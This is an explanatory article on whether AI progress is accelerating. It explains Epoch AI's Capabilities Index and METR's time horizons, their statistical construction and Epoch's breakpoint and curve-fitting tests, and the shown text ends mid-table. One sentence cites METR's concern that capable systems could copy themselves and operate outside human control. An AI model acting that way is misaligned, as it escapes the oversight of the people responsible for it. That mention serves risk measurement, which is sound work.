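# Is AI progress accelerating? What the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons show

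## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new AI models every few months, and researchers test each one against earlier models. People asking whether AI is improving faster most often cite two public series of test results. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI development, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score per model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, publishes time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. By 2026 analysts were reading both series as evidence that progress was accelerating, whereas in late 2024 much of the press and part of the industry had believed it was stalling.

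### The stalling argument of late 2024

For years developers had been able to predict how much models would improve as they were made bigger and trained on more data with more computing power. In 2020 OpenAI named these regularities "scaling laws" (Booth, 2024, *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*). In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of one another that scaling was producing smaller gains. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had reportedly disappointed in internal tests. Bloomberg's sources, in a report that NDTV carried, described similar trouble with Google's next Gemini model and said the timetable for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was slipping. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and for years a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that gains had plateaued from scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns the patterns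 of language from a vast body of text (quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*). Gary Marcus, a critic who had warned since 2022 that progress would hit a wall, told Booth that the field now seemed stuck and suggested that developers were running out of fresh data. At Georgetown Law, Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, took the reports as mounting evidence that the era of exponential growth might be ending.

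Industry leaders denied that progress was slowing. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "there is no wall", and Anthropic said it had seen no departure from the scaling laws. Both companies needed investors to believe in continued progress, so their denials carry limited weight. Sutskever's view carries limited weight too, because his new company had less computing power than its rivals and stood to gain if scale stopped mattering. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave a better reply, based on dates. GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3, with roughly 100 times the computing power behind it, and in November 2024 it was only about 20 months old. Another hundredfold step would have needed up to a million specialised chips, more than any known cluster then held. The lack of a successor by then was therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

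In *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (2024) also thought that opinion had shifted further than the evidence justified. They accepted that several companies had trained larger models and not released them, but said this could as easily reflect technical failures in the training runs as a limit to scaling. They also described another way to improve results, "inference scaling", which means using more computation when a model works on a problem rather than when developers train it.

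This last point largely explains how opinion could swing so far. The argument that progress was stalling concerned one ingredient, the size of pre-training runs, and drew much of its evidence from models that nobody outside the companies could test. It could have been right about that ingredient while the best released models improved faster by other means. Epoch AI later estimated that its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about seven months before the headlines. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd noted the irony that the faster trend began around the time people were declaring pre-training exhausted. Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, had already raised the possibility that the trend became faster in 2024.

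### Benchmarks, records and reasoning models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models released at different times. The frontier on a given date is the best score of any model released by then. A record model is one that scored higher on release than every earlier model. Epoch AI and METR usually fit their trend lines to record models only.

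A frontier never falls. It stays flat until a new record raises it, so its shape is sensitive to when companies release models. If a company splits one large improvement into four small releases, the chart gains three extra points without any extra progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a statistical comparison of several measures, therefore repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between records, and its main conclusions held.

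A different problem is saturation, which happens when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. If the top score on a test is 40%, 60%, 80%, 95% and 97% in successive years, the yearly gain shrinks from 20 points to 2. This looks like a slowdown, though the models may be improving as fast as ever on harder work that the test does not contain. Kwa and colleagues observed that individual benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly. But a test hard enough for the newest models tends to put all the old ones near zero. One ordinary benchmark can therefore rarely show whether progress has sped up over four or five years, so both Epoch AI and METR designed their measures to span a wider range of ability.

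A reasoning model is a model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Most of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour led to high-scoring attempts. Reinforcement learning suits problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Narayanan and colleagues noted that the early gains were large on mathematics and physics exams, smaller in biology, and negligible in English. A measure weighted towards mathematics and code would show a bigger advance from these models than a measure weighted towards prose.

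### Three kinds of acceleration

People who say that AI progress is accelerating may mean a level jump, a rate increase or a continuing acceleration, which have very different consequences. The invented scores below compare each with steady progress of 5 points a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 130 |
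| Level jump | 100 | 105 | 110 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| Rate increase | 100 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Continuing acceleration | 100 | 105 | 111 | 118 | 126 | 135 | 145 |

A level jump is a one-off gain. The frontier rises 15 points in year 4, then goes back to gaining 5 a year, so it stays 10 points above the old trend. In a rate increase, the yearly gain rises from 5 points to 10 and stays there, so the distance from the old trend grows every year. The date at which the slope changes, here year 3, is the breakpoint. Continuing acceleration has no single breakpoint because the yearly gain keeps growing, from 5 points to 6, then 7, and so on.

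The patterns differ little over the first few years. The level jump has the highest score in year 4 and ties with the rate increase at 130 in year 5. A straight line through the level-jump series from year 1 to year 5 would rise by 7.5 points a year, 50% faster than the true pace before and after the jump. If the same patterns continue to year 20, however, the level jump reaches 205, the rate increase 280 and the continuing acceleration 366. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which pattern is real, and forecasters need several records after the change to tell. Todd makes a similar point about a single strong model: one result above the trend line barely changes the best estimate of the trend.

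Real data can also combine the patterns. In its April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI tried eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the score, t is time and b is the constant yearly gain. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allows both a jump in level and a faster rate. Others steepen continuously, including a quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², and a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at date t₀. The two-line version predicted best on three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, but several of the steepening curves also did well. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier acknowledged that their method for detecting accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more continuous.

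The same ambiguity came up in November 2026, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He granted that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but he thought the scores of its unreleased models ruled that out.

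### Ordinary and logarithmic scales

For all of the scores in the table, a gain of 5 points counts the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI treats its index this way, so a speed-up in the ECI means more points per year than before.

Time horizons need different treatment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Suppose the frontier horizon doubles every year, from 15 minutes to 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours and then 4 hours. On an ordinary axis the curve gets steeper, because the yearly gains grow from 15 minutes to 2 hours. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 15 to 30 minutes takes up as much room as the step from 2 to 4 hours,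 and the series is a straight line.

A time horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every D days reaches H₀ × 2^(t/D) after t days. Its base-2 logarithm is log₂H₀ + t/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. Analysts call progress steady as long as D stays the same, even though the curve gets steeper on an ordinary axis. "Acceleration" in time horizons means that the doubling time D has become shorter.

The series above could accelerate in each of the three ways. If it doubles twice in the fourth year and then returns to one doubling a year, it runs 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 8 hours, which is a level jump. If it keeps doubling twice a year, the last value is 16 hours and the doubling time has fallen from twelve months to six, which is a rate increase. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the acceleration is continuing. Todd calls this last kind of growth "superexponential" and says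 that people in Silicon Valley argue over whether progress is exponential or superexponential, while most other people argue over whether AI has hit a plateau.

A claim of acceleration means little unless the scale is known, because a series that rises steadily on a logarithmic axis accelerates on an ordinary one. It is also easy to rescale a steadily rising index so that it curves upward. Epoch AI took logarithms of METR's time horizons before looking for a speed-up because progress then follows a roughly straight line, which is a sensible baseline for detecting change. That is a good reason to use a logarithmic axis, but neither axis is inherently correct.

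### From doubling time to yearly growth

Doubling times are hard to picture, and a yearly growth factor is often easier. The conversion takes one line:

yearly factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon doubles 365/131, or about 2.79, times a year, so it becomes about seven times as long (2 to the power 2.79). The doubling time of about seven months that Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025 gives a yearly growth factor of 2 to the power 12/7, or about 3.3. The doubling time in days is 365 times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For example, tenfold growth a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 110 days.

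The same acceleration can be expressed as several different percentages. If the doubling time drops from six months to four, it has fallen by a third, but the number of doublings a year has risen by 50%, from two to three, and the yearly growth factor has risen by 100%, from 4 to 8. The 50% figure is the change in the slope of the line on a logarithmic axis, so it is the one to compare with a percentage change in the slope of the ECI.

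### Why one measure tracks breadth and the other length

Epoch AI launched its index with nearly 40 underlying benchmarks so that it could track capabilities over longer periods without depending on any one test. Because the index combines so many tests, its unit has no everyday meaning. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If one model scores 5 points more than another, the score alone does not show what it can do that the other cannot.

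Kwa and colleagues at METR had a more specific worry, that highly capable systems could help to develop weapons, or copy themselves and operate outside human control. Doing either would take long chains of action with few mistakes. They objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial questions, often picked because current models fail them. METR therefore timed skilled people on tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and used those times to measure AI capability. Readers can easily picture an hour of expert work, but the measure mainly reflects work in these fields.

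Because of this difference, the two measures can rise at different rates. A model that became much better at mathematics could gain index points while its horizon on software tasks hardly changed. A model that learned to notice and fix its own mistakes might complete far longer tasks without knowing anything new. Kwa and colleagues thought that greater reliability and adaptation to mistakes were among the main reasons horizons had grown.

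## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

A model released in 2023 and a model released in 2026 may never have taken the same test, because few tests suit both. To compare them, Epoch AI adapted item response theory, a method that educational testers developed for students who sat different exams. A score depends on the student's ability and the exam's difficulty, and with enough overlapping results a statistician can estimate both together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method in full. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

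### The scores that go in

Ho and colleagues worked with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The index had grown to 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and by September Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59, with index values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes 32 from other groups' leaderboards, and takes 14 from developers' reports on their own models. Most of those 14 are older tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and WinoGrande (short sentences that require common sense). Without them, the index could not place weaker and earlier models. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because too few scores exist for them.

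Epoch AI first adjusts the raw scores. Guessing on a test with four options per question gets 25% right on average, so Epoch AI rescales the scores so that 25% counts as zero and 40% becomes 20%. It makes a similar correction at the top when a test contains errors. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers, so a perfect model could reach only 57%, which Epoch AI counts as full marks.

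A model often has several results on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, and Epoch AI keeps the highest. This suits an index of what a model can do at its best, but it favours models tested at many settings, since the highest of six noisy results will usually beat a single one.

The paper's 38 benchmarks did not include METR's time horizons, but the index's current 59 do, so the index is no longer fully independent of METR's measure.

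### How a score becomes an ability

Ho and colleagues' formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b is:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, which the paper calls capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as ability increases relative to difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

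For example, a model with capability 150 should score about 73% on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 145 and slope 0.2, because σ(0.2 × (150 − 145)) = σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

| Model's ability | Expected score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 50% | |
| 150 | 73% | 23 points |
| 155 | 88% | 15 points |
| 160 | 95% | 7 points |
| 165 | 98% | 3 points |

As scores approach 100%, equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score. Epoch AI has to infer ability from scores. On this benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 points of ability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5. Once a test is nearly saturated, a few lucky answers or faulty questions can therefore change the ability estimate a lot.

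Slopes differ widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply, but WeirdML is useful over a much wider range.

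### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard test, and a third model has taken both. Both tests have a slope of 0.2. The old model scores 73% on the easy test, so it is 5 points above that test's difficulty. The third model scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard test, so it is 15 points above the easy test's difficulty and 5 points below the hard test's. The hard test must therefore be 20 points harder than the easy one. The new model scores 73% on the hard test, so it is 5 points above the hard test, 25 above the easy test and 20 above the old model.

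With real data, the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so different links give slightly different answers. Ho and colleagues therefore had a computer search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They measured closeness by adding up the squared differences, with a small penalty against extreme values. The search uses no release dates or data on computing power, and it assumes nothing about how abilities change over time, so if the index rises faster after some date, that comes from the scores.

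Epoch AI still uses the same formula in the current version of the index, but now fits it with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty instead of one best value. The new method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it assumes less scatter near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to vary. A model's index value is the average of the plausible values for its ability.

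### The anchors at 130 and 150

Test scores can show only how models and benchmarks stand relative to one another. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The scale's zero point and unit therefore have to be chosen.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 of March 2023 came out at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 instead, and places every other model m by a linear conversion:

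ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

C_Sonnet and C_GPT-5 are the fitted abilities of the two anchor models. With the paper's values, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points, and GPT-4 scores 125.

The two anchor scores are arbitrary, and Epoch AI may change them as new models and benchmarks arrive. Different anchors would change how many points the frontier gains in a year, but not the ratio between the rates of progress in two periods, because both rates would be multiplied by the same factor. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore does not depend on the anchors.

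### Intervals and the four-benchmark minimum

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each index value. In the main index, the interval now runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the plausible abilities in the Bayesian fit. The older least-squares method produces intervals with a technique called the bootstrap, which *Domain-specific ECI* describes and which Epoch AI still uses for its separate indices of mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The bootstrap draws a new set of results at random from the model's real results, so that some appear twice and others drop out, and estimates the ability again. It does this many times, then cuts off the lowest and highest 5% of the estimates. A model whose value depends on one unusual result will get a wide interval.

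The two anchor models have no interval, since their values are fixed by definition. Every other interval describes how uncertain a model's position is relative to them. Epoch AI's edition of about 1 September 2026 gives these values:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 | 101.7 to 114.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
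| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

The intervals are narrowest near GPT-5 and widen in both directions. Early models have fewer useful scores because evaluators seldom test them on new benchmarks, most of which would be too hard for them anyway. Estimates for the newest models depend on hard benchmarks on which few models have yet scored well. The scale is also anchored to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so uncertainty about the true gap between them makes the size of an index point uncertain, and the error grows with every point beyond them.

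GPT-4's wide interval matters a lot for judging acceleration because GPT-4 is the usual starting point. The interval runs from 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to level with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, so the scores are compatible with anything from almost no progress to fairly rapid progress over that time.

A model needs at least four benchmark results to enter the index. With only one or two, a single odd result could determine the model's score. When Ho and colleagues lowered the requirement, most estimates barely changed, but more models received implausibly high or low ones. Epoch AI's current method also requires at least four of the results to lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling, since results outside that range reveal little about a model's ability.

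### Where the index is weak

The formula gives each model a single ability score, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. The simplification still works reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Epoch AI also found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both.

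The choice of benchmarks could still skew the result, so Ho and colleagues refitted the formula 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. With the full set, the yearly gain at the frontier was 0.55 of the paper's units. In 95% of the refits, it was between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the general pace doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks from Epoch AI's list are used, but it doesn't show what would happen with kinds of work that the list leaves out. Ho and colleagues thought the list leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

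Another weakness is that the people who test models choose which tests to run. Developers may publish only the results that make a model look good. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they include both good and bad results. Some models have too few results to be included in the index. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a value in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index but none in the main one, so the frontier of the main index can miss a strong model.

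Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a result with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about 3 points on the public scale, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar gaps. This is weak evidence that the problem is small, because the comparison covered only about 20 benchmarks and a published result doesn't reliably show that a developer trained for the test.

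Epoch AI has to keep adding harder tests as old ones saturate. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that seven more had just been added to the index. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new test, the data cannot distinguish a hard test from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues believed that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests. The first models to do well on such a test may then get too much credit until more results arrive. Related tests also count separately. Ho and colleagues pointed out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions.

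Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Converting the paper's values from late 2025 to the public scale shows the size of these changes, though the comparison is approximate because the test settings do not always match.

| Model | Late 2025, converted | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
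| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

None of the five moved by more than 1.5 points, and their order stayed the same. But small revisions matter when progress is slow. Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4, and its lead over GPT-4 fell from 1.7 points in the first column to 0.3 in the second. Revisions can also change which models hold records, and therefore which points analysts fit a trend line to. In the September edition, GPT-5 Pro holds a record at 150.3, just above GPT-5 at 150, and would lose it if its score were revised down by half a point.

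### Can the method detect an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden speed-up by running it on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. A typical simulation had about 600 models spread over ten years. The models' true abilities rose along a straight line until a chosen date, then rose two, four or eight times as fast, with random noise throughout. The simulation also had 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty rose at a steady pace. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers kept only scores between 5% and 95%.

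They then estimated the abilities from these scores alone, as they would with real data. They selected the record models and fitted two joined straight lines, using a computer to choose the breakpoint. They counted the run as a detection if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

The method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise affected the delay most. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the speed-up made little difference.

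Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with no speed-up. It raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They concluded that an alarm should prompt further investigation, not count as proof. Epoch AI's public summary gave the delay of two to three months but left out the false alarms, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

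With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm is limited evidence that progress has sped up. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of a speed-up, and the method never misses a real one. In 100 such cases, the method would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm should raise the analyst's estimate to only about 40%. A starting estimate of 50% would rise to about 72%.

The simulated data were also simpler than the real data. The simulation assigned benchmarks to models at random, whereas real evaluators choose them for a reason. Every simulated acceleration was a lasting increase in the rate of progress that began on a single date. Ho and colleagues did not simulate one-off jumps in capability, so their test doesn't show how often the method would mistake such a jump for a lasting acceleration.

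## Whether the Capabilities Index shows a speed-up

Epoch AI has tested its index for a speed-up three times, using data up to December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. Each time, it found that the frontier had risen faster since 2024 than before. The results are less consistent on whether the cause was a jump in level, a lasting change of pace or a mixture of the two.

### Two joined lines

For the first test, Epoch AI used scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The public index starts in 2023, so the researchers relaxed its entry rules to include earlier models with as few as three benchmark scores. Seventeen of the models set records, from DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021, score 104) to Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, score 154).

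The researchers then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time and t₀ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before t₀, so the frontier gains b points a year until then and b + c points a year afterwards. The researchers tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, leaving out dates near either end of the period. For each one, they found the values of a, b and c that gave the smallest sum of squared errors, and they kept the breakpoint with the smallest sum.

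The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI rounded this to a 90% acceleration in its headline. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a 40% acceleration, with a breakpoint in October 2024.

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because a single line is just the case where c is zero. To check whether the better fit justified the extra complexity, the researchers used two standard scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Lower is better on both:

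AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the sum of the squared errors, n is the number of data points (17) and k is the number of parameters. The first term measures how badly the curve fits, and the second penalizes complexity.

| | Parameters | Misfit term | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 44.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

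The second line improves the fit by 9.2. The penalty for the two extra parameters is 4 under the AIC and about 5.7 under the BIC, so two lines score better on both. Epoch AI converted the differences in score into odds in favour of two lines of 13.5 to 1 from the AIC and 5.7 to 1 from the BIC.

The researchers also used the bootstrap to see how much the result depended on particular records. Over 2,000 resampled sets of the 17 records, two lines beat one on the AIC 90% of the time and on the BIC about 80% of the time. A second bootstrap resampled the full set of models and worked out a new frontier each time. It gave these intervals:

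| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

### How much 17 records can prove

Odds of 13.5 to 1 are too high, because the AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when there are few data points. Statisticians often correct for this by adding 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1) to each score. With the correction, the gap between the two AIC scores shrinks from 5.2 to 2.7 and the odds fall to about 4 to 1.

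The AIC also counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although the computer picked the best of 5,000 dates. Moving the break by a day barely changes the fit, so the search really had only about a dozen distinct chances to find a bend, one for each gap between records in the middle of the period. That is still enough to find one in noise fairly often. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a similar search found a speed-up in 38% of the cases that had none.

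The rate before the break is especially uncertain. Only six of the 17 records came before 8 April 2024, and four of those six date from the winter of 2021 to 2022. One of the four, Megatron-Turing NLG, has a 90% interval from 94 to 127. Epoch AI urged caution with scores from before 2023, though it said that leaving them out did not change its conclusions much. The figure of 8.3 points a year also averages over very uneven progress. The frontier gained about 7 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then less than 1 point in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. As Epoch AI describes it, the bootstrap resampled the models but kept their scores fixed, so the interval of 1.3 to 3.1 does not account for errors in the scores.

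The date of the break is also puzzling, because its interval ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Taken literally, this would mean the speed-up began without them.

However, joined lines cannot jump, and this can push the breakpoint too early. Suppose the frontier gains 6 points a year, jumps by 5 points in September 2024 when a new kind of model arrives, and gains 14 points a year from then on. If the second line is extended backwards, the 5-point gap between the lines shrinks by 14 − 6 = 8 points a year, so they meet five-eighths of a year earlier, around the start of February 2024. A joined-line fit will tend to put the change of slope near that date, even though the slope changed in September.

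A jump could even explain most of the apparent change in pace. The 17 published scores also fit a frontier that rose by a constant 8.8 points a year, with a single jump of about 7 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December. This model has four parameters too, and its AIC of 44.6 is only 1 point worse than that of the joined lines. At the end of 2025, the index was good evidence that something had changed in 2024, but it barely distinguished a rate increase from a level jump.

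### Eight curves and four measures

The first test compared the joined lines only with a single straight line, and Epoch AI left smooth curves for later work. Its report of April 2026 took them up. Besides the straight line, the separate lines for reasoning and other models, the quadratic and the hyperbola, Epoch AI tried four more:

- one line or two joined lines, whichever had the better BIC
- a line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time, y = a + t(b + c × ln t)
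- a power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1
- an exponential, y = a + b × e^(ct)

The researchers also changed the test, judging each curve by how well it predicted held-back scores rather than how closely it fitted the scores. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to records up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions fell from later scores. They then added the next record and repeated the process, continuing to the end of the data. This method, called expanding-window validation, guards against curves that bend to follow noise, because such curves fit past scores well but predict later ones badly.

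The researchers measured the misses by root mean square error. If a curve predicts 145 and 150 for two models that score 147 and 151, the misses are 2 and 1, and the root mean square error is √((4 + 1)/2), or about 1.6 points. They calculated this error for the next record alone and for all records within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had decided beforehand to rely mainly on the six-month error, since six months is long enough for a real forecast and short enough for the available data.

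They also prepared the data in four ways, because the pace of releases can distort a trend. One version used only models that set a record. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The last two gave every day a value. For example, if a record of 140 is followed 100 days later by a record of 150, one version stays at 140 until the new record, while the other rises by 0.1 points a day. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

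The report covered four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index and the WeirdML V2 index. The researchers used the January 2026 edition of METR's time horizons and took their logarithms before the analysis. They built the mathematics and WeirdML V2 indexes with the same kind of formula as the ECI, but applied it to individual questions. The mathematics index combined several competition-style tests with FrontierMath, and the WeirdML V2 index measured performance on unusual machine-learning tasks.

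| Measure | First forecasts used data up to | Best predictor | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Strong |
| METR 50% time horizon | January 2024 | Separate lines | Strong |
| Mathematics | September 2024 | Separate lines | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | One straight line | None |

On the first three measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first test could not represent this pattern because it used joined lines.

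To test how decisive the win was, the researchers dropped one data point at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and checked whether a different curve then won. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed on the list of best performers. Several steepening curves stayed on the list, so Epoch AI said it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The forecasting test also provides less evidence than its many windows suggest, because the ECI forecasts covered only the 22 months from June 2024 to April 2026, which is fewer than four separate six-month periods. The researchers also chose their curves with hindsight, and holding back later scores does not remove that advantage. In June 2024, for example, nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because no such models existed yet.

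The three positive results are also not independent, since FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. Programming and mathematics dominate all three. Epoch AI pointed out that AI companies have deliberately worked on these fields, where computers can check the answers. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose quality is harder to check.

WeirdML V2 partly fits that warning. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on this setting. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope could easily not show up. The lack of a speed-up there casts some doubt on how general the acceleration was, but it isn't good evidence that progress on such tasks stayed steady.

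### A straight line since September 2024

The third test used the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, without the extra models from before 2023. Epoch AI split the record models into two series and fitted a straight line to each. The reasoning series gained 14 points a year and the other gained 6.

The two series overlap from September 2024 to February 2025, when companies were still releasing both reasoning and non-reasoning models, so their rates are not simply rates before and after a date. GPT-4.5, for example, set a record in the non-reasoning series at 137.6, although o1, a reasoning model, had already reached 142.7. Every model released after GPT-4.5 counts as a reasoning model, which Epoch AI acknowledged is a simplification.

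The reasoning series shows how steady the recent trend was. The last column gives each score's distance from the fitted line on the day of release.

| Reasoning record | Released | ECI | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | −0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | −0.3 |
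| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | −0.9 |
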